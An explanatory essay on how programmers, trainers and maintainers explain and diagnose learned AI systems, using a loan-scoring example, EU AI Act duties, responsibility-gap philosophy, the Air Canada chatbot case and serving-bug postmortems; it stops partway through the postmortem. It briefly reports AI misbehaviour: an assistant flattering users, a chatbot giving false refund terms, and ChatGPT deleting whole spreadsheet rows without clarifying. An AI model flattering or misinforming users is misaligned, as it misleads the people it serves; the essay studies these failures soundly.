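# Explaining why a learned AI system behaves as it does: what programmers, trainers and maintainers can find out and tell others

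## Learned systems, the people who work on them, and kinds of explanation

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data, or to scores for good and bad results, rather than from rules a person wrote. Spam filters, many credit scores and chatbots such as ChatGPT are learned systems. People who use these systems, or are affected by their decisions, often want to know why a system did what it did. This is harder to explain than the behaviour of ordinary software, because nobody wrote down the rule the system follows. Somebody has to work it out afterwards from the data, the training, the surrounding software and the outputs. Researchers call this field explainable AI or interpretability, and they still disagree about what counts as an explanation.

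### A written rule and a learned one

A lender that wants to sort loan applications could have an employee write a rule in code that refuses anyone who has missed more than one payment in the past two years. When a customer asks about a refusal, the lender can point to that line of code, and the employee can explain why she wrote it.

The lender could instead hand its records of past loans to a training procedure. Each record holds a borrower's income, the number of payments the borrower had missed before, and whether the lender got its money back. The procedure adjusts a few numbers until the scores they produce separate the good loans from the bad ones as well as they can. Suppose it settles on this formula, a made-up one small enough to check by hand:

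*s* = −1 + 0.05 × income in thousands − 0.9 × missed payments

The lender approves the loan if *s* is at least 0. An applicant with an income of 30 thousand and 2 missed payments scores −1 + 1.5 − 1.8 = −1.3, so the lender refuses.

The numbers −1, 0.05 and −0.9 are the model's parameters, also called weights. Nobody chose the −0.9, but anyone can see that it makes a missed payment lower the score by as much as 18,000 of income raises it. A model that a person can follow from start to finish like this is called interpretable. People did make decisions about the model, such as which old loans to include, which two facts to look at and where to put the cut-off, but the weights don't show any of them.

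### From raw text to a product

A large language model, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, produces text by computing a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, picking one, and repeating. Its parameters also come from fitting, but in several rounds, each run by different people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of general-purpose AI, describes six stages, from collecting data to updating the system after release, and notes that they often overlap.

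Developers and data workers first collect and clean text. They decide which sources to use, which duplicates to drop and which material is too harmful to keep. In pretraining, the model learns to predict this text, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which is of little use to an ordinary customer. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, explains that a base model treats an instruction as text to continue, not as a command, so a question may produce more questions.

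Supervised fine-tuning deals with this. The model trains further on examples of instructions with suitable answers, and whoever writes or picks the examples decides how long answers should be, what tone they should take and when the model should refuse. Many developers then collect preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become a reward signal, a score used to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some methods skip the second model and adjust the parameters directly from the comparisons. Preferences can also come from sources other than hired raters. *From Tokens To Agents* lists upvoted Reddit comments and other AI systems, so forum users may have helped decide how a model sounds.

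For mathematics and programming, a program can both check the answer and assign the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, says that developers of such systems often skip preference tuning. It attributes the model's knowledge to pretraining, its form to fine-tuning and its taste to preference tuning, although these stages overlap more than that division suggests. The book also points out that reinforcement learning can only strengthen attempts that the model already makes. If a reward made a bad habit common, the model already had that habit, perhaps very rarely, and finding the reward explains only why it spread.

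The public uses AI models as parts of larger systems. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and other applications. The product layer is everything between the user and the model. It includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), the default settings, any memory of earlier conversations, and the tools the model can call. Programmers decide most of this, and a customer company may change some of it. For example, a shop that builds a service chatbot on another firm's model writes its own system prompt but usually doesn't change the model's parameters.

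Suppose an assistant opens every reply by praising the question. The fine-tuning examples may have been full of such praise, or raters may have preferred answers that flattered them. Or the system prompt may contain an instruction to be warm, which someone could quickly delete. The praise looks the same to the user in each case, but a different person would be able to explain it.

### Programmers, trainers and maintainers

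Work on a learned system divides into three roles. A programmer writes the code around the model, which includes the training code, the software that serves the model to users, and the product and its tools. A trainer chooses the data, examples, ratings or rewards from which the model learns. A maintainer watches the system in use, investigates faults and changes it. These roles need not match job titles. At a small lender one person may fill all three, and a programmer who writes the automatic checker for mathematics answers is doing a trainer's work, since the checker's scores shape the model. The roles may also be split between organisations. The provider develops the system and supplies it under its own name, the deployer uses it in its own business, and the law can give them different duties.

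An older and better-known division of labour sounds similar. In 2017 James Wilson, Paul Daugherty and Nicola Morini-Bianzino, drawing on a study by the consultancy Accenture of more than 1,000 large companies, forecast three new categories of job: "trainers, explainers, and sustainers". In their MIT Sloan Management Review article, *The Jobs That Artificial Intelligence Will Create*, they imagined trainers teaching chatbots to notice sarcasm and "empathy trainers" teaching digital assistants compassion. The article gave no figures for any of this, as one reader complained in a comment. Shine, in *We often hear that AI will take our jobs*, reports that a later World Economic Forum white paper on language models used the same three words for the areas where it forecast the fastest growth in opportunities. This shows the forecast's influence but not its accuracy. The forecast also made explaining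 a separate job, but the praise example suggests that a specialist explainer would still have to get the facts from whoever wrote the prompt or chose the ratings.

### Why nobody can read a large network

Reading the loan model's parameters explains its decision. A language model has billions of parameters, and reading just one billion of them, at one per second, would take more than thirty years. The main difficulty, though, is working out what each parameter means. In the loan formula, the 0.05 applies to income, a named quantity. A weight in a large network sets the strength of a connection between two internal nodes, and what passes between them is a pattern that emerged in training and that nobody labelled. The effect of one weight also depends on the rest of the input and on many other weights, whereas in the loan model one missed payment always offsets 18,000 of income.

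The developer can still record every step of the calculation exactly. Karimi (2026) argues in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* that research on the internal workings of networks has the full chain of causes available, but a person cannot follow billions of small steps, so someone has to group them into larger parts that people can understand.

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three obstacles to understanding a system. A company or state may keep the system's workings secret. The person asking may lack the technical knowledge to follow them. And the scale of machine learning, with its many interacting parameters, may prevent even an expert with full access from understanding the system.

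The loan applicant faces the first two. The lender may not publish its formula, partly out of fear that applicants will game it, and an applicant who obtained it might not know what a weight of −0.9 means. Publishing the formula and having an employee briefly explain it would solve both problems. With a large language model, all three apply at once. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how most advanced models are developed, safeguarded and tested, and least of all about those that companies use only internally. Disclosure and teaching would help with this, but neither would make the network readable. In its strict sense, the word "opaque" describes this last condition.

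### Four questions in one

"Why did it do that?" can mean at least four things, and it is easy to ask one and get the answer to another.

The applicant may be asking about this one refusal. For the loan model, the whole answer is a starting value of −1, 1.5 for income and −1.8 for missed payments, and the only evidence needed is the formula and the applicant's file. For a language model, an investigator first needs a record of the exact text that reached the model, including the system prompt and anything added by memory or tools, along with the model's version and settings. A user's screenshot shows very little of this. Chance may also be part of the answer, because the same model can produce different outputs from identical inputs on different runs (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026, *From Plausible to Actionable*).

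Or the question may be about a habit, such as why this model penalizes missed payments so heavily or why that assistant flatters people. Investigators need many outputs, from varied inputs, to establish that the habit exists, and then they have to look at the training data, the instructions to raters and the rewards to explain it. The lender can see from the −0.9 how much a missed payment counts, but the reason lies in the old loan records. Borrowers with missed payments may really have defaulted far more often, or most of the records may come from a recession, and the formula would look the same either way.

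A maintainer often asks why the behaviour *changed*. To find out, they need two versions of the system, a log of what people altered between them, and the same inputs run through both. If last year's loan model had used −0.2 where the present one uses −0.9, the same applicant would have scored 0.1 and got the loan. A chatbot's behaviour may have changed because a programmer edited the system prompt while the parameters stayed the same, and studying the present model alone would not reveal that edit.

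Lastly, the applicant may want to know what would have changed the decision. An income of 56 would have brought the score to exactly 0, and no missed payments would have brought it to 0.5. These statements are counterfactual explanations. To find one, an investigator changes the inputs and runs the model again, which requires permission to use the model but not access to its parameters. The explanation describes only the model's response. If the applicant raises the income by changing jobs but misses a payment during the move, the model would still refuse the application.

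Karimi argues this last point strongly, saying that complete answers about data, models and decisions all require the true causal model of whatever the question concerns, but concedes that such a model is difficult to get. This is a persuasive standard for a perfect answer, but requiring it in practice would leave most people with no answer at all, and the applicant can make good use of "56, or no missed payments" in the meantime. Karimi's sorting of questions is still useful. "Why are most successful applicants male?" concerns the world that produced the data, while "how can I change my loan rejection?" concerns a decision. The sorting has no separate category for change over time.

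A question about a single decision can have more than one correct answer, depending on what the decision is compared with. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what the social sciences know about explanation, stresses that why-questions are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened rather than another. If someone asks why the lender refused this applicant and not a colleague who also earns 30 but has never missed a payment, the answer is the missed payments. If the comparison is with a neighbour who has also missed two payments but earns 60, the answer is the applicant's income.

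### Who is asking

A feature attribution plot shows how much each input counted towards an output. A developer and a regulator can study the same plot and disagree about whether it explains anything. *Explanation for Whom?* (2026) starts from that case and concludes that an explanation can explain something only in relation to the question a person is asking. It proposes keeping one record per decision that answers several legitimate questions and shows where the answers differ.

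An earlier paper, *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018), sorted the people around a machine learning system into six roles and used a loan application as one example.

| Role | In the loan case | What they want from an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Creators | The lender's developers, or an outside firm | To understand the system well enough to improve it |
| Operators | Staff who deal with applicants | To enter the right data and pass on useful information |
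| Executors | Senior staff who set the rules for decisions | To be sure that the decisions are good ones |
| Decision-subjects | The applicant | To challenge the decision or change it |
| Data-subjects | Earlier applicants and others in the training data | To know how their data affects other people |
| Examiners | Regulators and the ombudsman | To check compliance and reconstruct past decisions |

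The interests in the last column conflict. The lender fears revealing the information that the applicant wants in order to get a better score. Examiners need the system to store its past decisions and their explanations, or to reproduce them exactly, and Tomsett and colleagues warn that this may require a lot of resources when a model keeps changing. They also distinguish an explanation, the information a system provides, from an interpretation, the understanding a person gains from it. A lender can give people plenty of information from which they gain no understanding.

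This scheme groups programmers, trainers and maintainers together as "creators". That may be fine for a regulator, but it hides who made which choice, a distinction that is useful to someone trying to find out why a chatbot flatters people.

Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object on wider grounds to classifying people by role. They argue that a person's role does not determine what that person knows or needs. Some schemes class both doctors and patients as "consumers" of a diagnostic model, although the two need quite different explanations. An auditor may want the same case-by-case detail as a developer without having the developer's training. People also learn, so their needs change while their role stays the same. Suresh and colleagues therefore describe a person by three types of knowledge: formal (from textbooks), instrumental (from using tools)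 and personal (from lived experience). Each type can concern machine learning, the field the data comes from, or the wider social setting. They describe needs separately, as long-term goals, the shorter-term objectives that serve them, and immediate tasks. They coded 58 papers on interpretability this way and found that the scheme could describe the people and needs in all of them.

A person's role does not show everything they know. A loan applicant may know nothing of statistics but know that one of the two missed payments was the bank's own mistake. That fact appears nowhere in the model and would matter more to the case than any account of the weights. But nine kinds of knowledge and three levels of need are a lot to ask about before writing a letter. The six roles are a reasonable first guess at who will ask for an explanation, as long as nobody assumes that an applicant knows nothing.

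### Faithful and plausible

Suppose the lender writes to the applicant that it refused them because they had been in their present job for only a short time. The model has no input for time in a job. The explanation is plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, since lenders do care about such things. It is not faithful, meaning that it does not match what produced the result. Anyone who has the formula can quickly catch the error, but an opaque model has no formula to check the explanation against.

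In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn that it is dangerous to confuse a convincing explanation with one that reflects the model's reasoning. They describe a judge who is shown a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, that may be the worst case. People cannot guard against this by inspecting explanations carefully, because if they understood the model well enough to judge an explanation, they would not need it.

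An explanation can also help people do their work without describing the model accurately. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and distrust the others, and they would make better decisions even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

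Plausibility also varies with the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may impress a patient while a doctor spots its flawed reasoning. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites work by Danry and colleagues in which deliberately misleading explanations could persuade people more than accurate ones.

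An explanation can still be useful without being perfectly faithful. Any explanation that a person can follow is an approximation that loses information, and for some inputs it will not match what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that strictly faithful explanations of such models will probably never be found, so they propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model, task and range of inputs. A method might be faithful enough when the task is judging the sentiment of film reviews, but not when it is answering questions.

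## Who has to diagnose and correct a deployed system

Somebody has to examine the system or its records to check whether an explanation is faithful, and the person who receives a complaint often can't examine either. Suppose one company trains a language model, a second uses it to build a product that helps lenders assess applications, and a lender buys the product. The table shows what each company can usually see and change when the model runs on the first company's computers. The decision threshold is the score an application needs for approval, and the logs are the software's records of what it received and produced.

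| Part | Model builder | Product company | Lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Sees and changes them | Neither, unless the builder sells fine-tuning, which changes them without showing them | Neither |
| Training data | Sees and changes it | Sees and changes only the examples it adds | Neither |
| Reward signal | Sees and changes it | Usually neither | Neither |
| System prompt | May see it in its logs, doesn't change it | Sees and changes it | Usually neither, though some products let customers add instructions |
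| Decision threshold | Neither | Sees it and sets the default | Often sees it and changes it within limits |
| Logs | Sees what entered and left the model, and decides how long to keep it | Sees what the product did before and after calling the model, and decides what to record | Sees the results and its own staff's decisions |

Contracts can change most of these cells. If the builder publishes the parameters, the product company can run, inspect and retrain the model itself. But it still lacks the original training data and reward signal, so it can't look up why training produced the behaviour it observes.

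The applicant complains to the lender, which can adjust little except the threshold. The model builder could retrain the model but never hears from the applicant. Following one application from start to finish requires logs from all three companies.

### How a fault report gets stuck

The same thing can happen with a model small enough to read. Suppose a modelling firm supplies the loan formula from the earlier example, which subtracts 0.9 for each missed payment and approves applicants who score 0 or above. In preparing its data, the firm counted a payment as missed only if it came more than 30 days late. A software company builds a lending platform around the formula and sells the platform to a bank. An engineer at the software company later updates the platform, and the new version counts every late payment as missed.

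One of the bank's customers earns 40 thousand and has paid late twice, once by two months and once by four days. Before the update, this customer had one missed payment and a score of −1 + 2 − 0.9 = 0.1, enough for the loan. After the update, the customer has two missed payments and a score of −0.8, so the bank refuses the loan.

The customer complains. A branch employee can see the refusal and the score but not how the platform counted the payments, so she passes the complaint to the bank's support desk. The support desk confirms that the platform is running and forwards the complaint to the software company. An engineer there confirms that the platform sent the model two numbers and got a score back without an error, then forwards the complaint to the modelling firm. An analyst there enters 40 and 2, gets −0.8, and closes the complaint because the model works as specified.

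Each party checked its own part correctly, but no check covered the meaning of "missed", which the modelling firm defined and the software company changed. To find this fault, someone would have to compare the customer's payment dates, which the bank holds, with the inputs the platform sent and the definition used for the training data. The bank has the best reason to make this comparison but may have no right to see the inputs or the definition.

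The bank can still settle the complaint by lowering the threshold to −0.8, but that would not fix the fault. This customer would get the loan, and so would everyone on the same income who really had missed two payments.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives some of these people legal duties. Its main requirements concern high-risk systems. These include systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit assessment, and certain AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. In the bank's case, the provider is probably the software company, because it sells the scoring system under its own name. The bank is the deployer, and the modelling firm is a supplier.

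The table summarises seven articles. The wording of five of them is in the European Commission's *Article 20*, *Article 25*, *Article 26* and *Article 72*, and in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires for a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically logs events useful for spotting risks and monitoring its use |
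| 13 | Provider | Give deployers instructions that let them interpret the output and know the system's limits |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it, override its output and stop it |
| 20 | Provider | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the Act's rules, tell deployers, and investigate the causes of a risk |
| 25 | Providers, their suppliers, and anyone who rebrands or substantially modifies a system | Share information and technical access; take on the provider's duties after such a change |
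| 26 | Deployer | Appoint competent overseers, monitor the system, report risks, suspend use if necessary, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime |

Most of these duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), which postponed the part containing Articles 12, 13, 14, 20, 25 and 26. That part will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, which include credit assessment according to the National Law Review, and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

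Article 72 is in a different chapter, and the Omnibus did not postpone it. The law firm A&O Shearman's guide *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the remaining provisions without a new date apply from 2 August 2026. In Digital Policy Alert's tracker of regulation, the entry *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists Article 72 as in force from that day for providers of some Annex I systems.

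It is unclear what such a provider must do now. Article 72 requires the provider to check that a system still meets certain requirements, but those requirements have been postponed, as have the rules that classify a system as high-risk. The amended Article 111 also exempts systems that reach the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, that exemption covers everything on sale today, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans.

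The exemption may also affect maintenance by giving suppliers a reason to prefer smaller fixes. A supplier that puts its scoring system on the market before December 2027 can keep selling the same design without meeting the high-risk rules. If it later makes a significant redesign to correct a fault, it must meet all of those rules.

Once the duties apply, they would partly help with the stuck complaint. Article 26 requires the bank to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. If the bank has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Under Article 20 the provider must then investigate the causes with the deployer that reported the risk, so the software company could no longer settle the matter by confirming that its platform was running.

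But under the Act, the risk must be to health, safety or fundamental rights, and a single refused loan may not look like one. Somebody at the bank would probably have to notice a pattern of refusals first. Under Article 26, a financial institution is also considered to have met its general monitoring duty if it follows the governance rules in financial services law, so how well the bank monitors the system may depend more on those rules than on the AI Act.

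Article 25 requires the software company and the modelling firm to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply, and the Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. The bank is not a party to that agreement, so if it wants the definition of a missed payment, it has to secure a right to it in its own contract.

The bank could also become a provider by putting its own name on the scoring system or by substantially modifying it. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that was not planned for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Moving the cut-off within a range that the software company planned for would probably not count, while retraining the model on the bank's own customers might. The original provider would then have to tell the bank about known limitations and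 ways the system fails, and give it targeted access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A supplier of a general-purpose chatbot could therefore avoid the duty by saying so in its terms, even if customers then used the chatbot to assess loans.

A log showing the inputs 40 and 2 and the output −0.8 would be accurate and complete but would not reveal the fault. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs, timestamps and model versions is not enough when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from confusion about roles, delegation and oversight. A record of who changed the payment count and whom they told would also be useful to the bank.

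The Act's categories may also fit some supply chains badly. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the regulation think tank CERRE, observes that real chains are often far more complex and changeable than the Act's roles allow for. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the AI Office, the Commission's body for AI, is preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the chain.

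### What developers say about dividing the work

Interviews suggest that responsibility is often unclear even inside one company. Nahar, Lewis and colleagues (2021) interviewed 45 people from 28 organisations for *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, a study of how data scientists and software engineers work together. Twenty-three worked mainly on machine learning and nine mainly on software. The researchers deliberately recruited most of the participants from outside the largest technology companies.

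The organisations had no common structure. In 13 of them, people built the model first and a product around it later. In another 13 they added a model to an existing product, and in two they worked on both at once. In the model-first organisations with separate teams, the product team usually joined late and had little bargaining power. In many of the others, the product team held the power, and the data scientists had to accept its decisions about data.

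One organisation closely resembled the bank. A small team developed and used a product for checking the quality of a production process, and four data scientists at another company built the model. The product team supplied the data and dominated the negotiations, and one of the data scientists said of the choice of data, "I had no say on that."

Disagreements about data were the most common complaint in the study. Written descriptions of the data were almost never good enough for the people building the models, and some kept the missing details in their heads. Data sources changed without warning, which caused problems for teams that had not checked their assumptions about the data. Most organisations had no monitoring to detect such changes. The altered payment count is an ordinary example of this problem.

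The interviews also suggest one reason teams may be unprepared when asked to explain a decision. People who commissioned models mostly specified accuracy and data security. Only two participants from model teams reported receiving any requirement about fairness, and the researchers heard of no requirement for explainability at this stage. A data scientist with no such requirement has little reason to keep the records needed to explain a decision later.

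The study shows what kinds of problem occur, but not how common they are. It included few managers and no clients, and the researchers interviewed only one person at several organisations. They sent a draft to the participants, and the ten who commented broadly agreed with it. The interviews also predate ChatGPT, so they don't cover companies that rent a large language model from a supplier they may never speak to.

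David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus come closer to that situation in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023). They interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, open-source projects and universities about guidelines that ask developers to consider possible harms. The engineers often felt that the questions the guidelines raised were outside their power, competence or responsibility. Some of the work went to low-status staff, and the engineers regarded some of it as a job for the next or previous person in the supply chain.

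Widder and Nafus attribute this partly to modularity, the practice of building software from parts that people can use without knowing what is inside them. Modularity lets a small company build a product on someone else's model. It also makes it reasonable for an engineer to say "that isn't my part", and in the bank's case everyone who handled the complaint could truthfully say so. Another checklist would still leave the analyst at the modelling firm without the customer's payment dates.

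### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think the trouble goes deeper than poor organisation. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines cause some harms for which nobody can fairly take the blame. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if that person has control over it, which requires knowing how it will behave and being able to choose otherwise.
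2. The maker or operator of an ordinary machine has this control. If the machine fails in normal use, the maker answers for it, and if the operator ignores the instructions, the operator does.
3. A learning machine gets its behaviour from experience, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict in principle everything it will do.
4. They therefore lack the necessary control over some of its actions.
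5. It would be unfair to hold them responsible for those actions, and there is nobody else to hold responsible.

Matthias did not think that society could realistically give up such machines, so he expected the gap to remain.

Premise 3 is most convincing for a machine that keeps learning while people use it. Many deployed systems keep the same parameters until a new version is released, so their makers can test each version before releasing it. But testing can't cover every input to a large language model, so some of the unpredictability remains.

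The first premise is easier to attack, because people often accept responsibility without being able to predict exactly what will happen. A lender can't know which applicants its model will wrongly refuse, but it can be sure there will be some and estimate how many. That seems enough to oblige it to watch for mistakes and correct them. In a related reply, *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), Deborah Johnson argues that whether a gap appears depends on how people decide to assign responsibility, and that the technology's complexity alone does not determine this. On this view, people who choose to deploy a machine they can't fully predict remain answerable for that choice.

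This reply works better for some kinds of responsibility than for others. Suppose the bank tested the model properly, monitored it and acted quickly on complaints, but still wrongly refused someone. The bank can owe that person a correction and compensation even if no employee deserves blame.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci separate these issues in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021). A culpability gap, Matthias's main concern, exists when nobody deserves blame for a harm. In a moral accountability gap, the people involved can't understand what happened or explain it to those affected. A public accountability gap is the equivalent for officials who owe the public an account of their decisions. An active responsibility gap exists when people don't recognise or can't carry out their duty to prevent future harm. Paying the customer would not close the moral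 accountability gap facing the branch employee who can't explain the refusal, or the active responsibility gap that Widder and Nafus's engineers describe.

Helen Nissenbaum described a different obstacle in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), which she called the problem of "many hands", a phrase from the political theorist Dennis Thompson. When many people contribute to a system, each may do or know too little to be singled out as responsible. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six known patients between 1985 and 1987, after failures in software, hardware and the handling of reports.

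Matthias describes cases where nobody could have known what the machine would do. Nissenbaum's problem of many hands arises when several people may each have known part of it. The bank's complaint is a problem of many hands, because the formula is short, fixed and readable, yet the report still gets stuck. Both problems can occur together with a large language model. Companies that blame a model's opacity should first show that nobody changed the data, the prompt or the threshold.

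Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares some human operators to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. She argues that the person nearest an automated system may absorb the blame for its failure and protect the technology's reputation, despite having had little control over the system. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and suddenly left the pilots in control.

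A loan officer who must approve each of the platform's recommendations could easily end up in this position. If she has two minutes per file and can't see how the platform counted the payments, her signature makes her someone to blame but adds little oversight. The AI Act sensibly requires that overseers have authority and support, but a bank could formally comply while giving her no time to disagree.

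### A chatbot cannot answer for itself

A Canadian case shows that a tribunal can decide who is responsible without knowing how a system works. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page that said the policy did not cover completed travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, travelled, and applied for the reduction, which Air Canada refused.

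An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the company had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The report had therefore reached someone who could pass it on for correction, but the airline still refused to pay.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there. It also found that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. The tribunal ordered Air Canada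 to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation.

The case supports the view that a company remains responsible for a system it chooses to deploy, but it is a small claim and does not bind other courts. It also concerned false information on a company's own website, which is simpler than a dispute over a credit score that passed through three companies.

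The decision does not explain why the chatbot gave the false answer. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot, and the tribunal did not need any to decide the claim. The answer could have come from an outdated document, a badly written rule or a language model's hallucination. Each would need a different repair, so a company can lose such a case and pay the customer without knowing what to fix.

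### Assigning the work

A workable assignment of responsibility starts with a named owner for each part of the system. *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2023) proposes that the owner of each component approve its documentation, that teams track any changes, and that everyone use terms that all the roles understand. The paper's proposal alone does not show that these practices reduce faults. In the bank's case, somebody would have owned the definition of "missed payment" and had to approve the platform's update. The connections between parts also need owners, since the bank's fault lay in a connection.

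Reports also need to stay open after one company finds no fault in its own part. The simplest arrangement is for one person, probably at the bank, to keep the complaint open until someone has explained the result or all the companies agree that they can't. That person needs to know whom to contact at each supplier and how quickly the supplier must reply. They should also tell the branch what they found, because the branch employee will speak to the customer.

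Someone must have the authority to stop the system without waiting for a full explanation. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It recommends instead a named reviewer, a decision they can make, the condition that triggers it, a route for escalation and a record of what happened. The bank might let its head of lending suspend automatic refusals and send those applications to staff if the refusal rate rises by a fifth in a week. She can roll the platform back to last month's version only if the software company has kept that version and is willing to run it.

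Finally, the bank needs to secure access to evidence before signing the contract, while it can still choose another supplier. The list in Article 25 is a useful starting point even where the law does not require it: technical documentation, known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The bank should add advance notice of changes, the exact inputs behind any disputed score, and the definitions used in the training data. A supplier may reasonably refuse to hand over its parameters or other customers' records, but it could still run the bank's disputed cases through the old and new versions and return the results. In this case, the results would have shown one missed payment before the update and two after it.

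## From a complaint to its cause

The bank needed only one comparison to find the fault because somebody already suspected the platform's update. Investigators usually start with just a complaint from users that an assistant has got worse or picked up an odd habit, and by then many people have changed the model, the prompt, the settings or the servers.

The steps in the table run roughly from least to most work. In the earlier example of an assistant that praises its users' questions, a programmer may have recently added a friendly line to the system prompt. Checking for that first could avoid weeks of searching the training data.

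| Step | Who does it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Measure how often it happens and compare with a baseline | Maintainer | Replies from before and after the complaints, and a written rule for counting |
| 2. Find the date it began | Maintainer | Daily counts and a log of every release |
| 3. Split the traffic by model version, setting and user group | Maintainer | Logs that record all three for each reply |
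| 4. Check the serving software and the product layer | Programmer | The prompts, default settings and server configuration on each date |
| 5. Reproduce the behaviour | Programmer or maintainer | The exact input that reached the model, with its version and settings |
| 6. Compare training rewards and data | Trainer | Scored outputs from training, and training examples that people can search |
| 7. Change the suspected cause and nothing else | Whoever owns the suspected part | An altered version to run beside the current one |

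The maintainer first decides what counts as praise, then counts it in 1,000 replies from before the complaints and 1,000 recent ones. A rise from 40 to 120 is far too big to be chance, but one from 40 to 48 could easily be. In the second case, users may have started noticing a habit that was always there. If the rise is real, the maintainer uses daily counts to find when it began, then looks for a release on that date.

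Splitting the traffic can narrow the search quickly. An overall rate of 12% might mean that everyone gets praise in 12% of replies, or that nine-tenths of users get it in 4% of replies and the rest, who have a new default setting, get it in 84%. In the second case, the setting is the obvious thing to check first.

Chance also makes faults harder to reproduce. If a fault appears in about one of every 50 runs, a programmer needs about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

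Steps 1 to 3 and step 6 find things that occur together with the behaviour. These correlations can mislead, for example when a new setting and a new model go out on the same day. Step 7 is an intervention, in which somebody changes the suspected cause, keeps everything else the same and counts again. This takes minutes if the suspected cause is a line in a prompt, but requires retraining a model if it is a training reward.

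A company that waits for complaints will miss faults that users don't notice. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI looks for them. Language models read conversations from users whose settings allow it, pick out those in which the user's mood worsens, and judge whether ChatGPT did something wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's published rules for its models. In one, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro to delete some data. ChatGPT didn't ask which cells the user meant, and supplied code that deleted entire rows.

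The models then group similar cases. Using only the conversations, they found differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 that users had already described publicly. This helps with the first three steps, but a worsening mood doesn't show that the assistant caused it. The signal would also tend to miss flattery that people enjoy.

### Three bugs in the serving software

In early August 2025, some users of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, reported that its answers had gotten worse. The company opened an investigation in late August, once the reports became frequent and persistent. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), engineers found three separate bugs in the software and servers that run the models.

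The first bug began on 5 August, when the routing software started sending 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for a forthcoming version that could take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, which accidentally sent many more requests to the wrong ones. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

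Some users were affected more than others because the routing was "sticky". If one message went to the wrong server, the same person's next message was likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message misrouted. Engineers corrected the routing on 4 September, but the fix did not reach every platform until 18 September.

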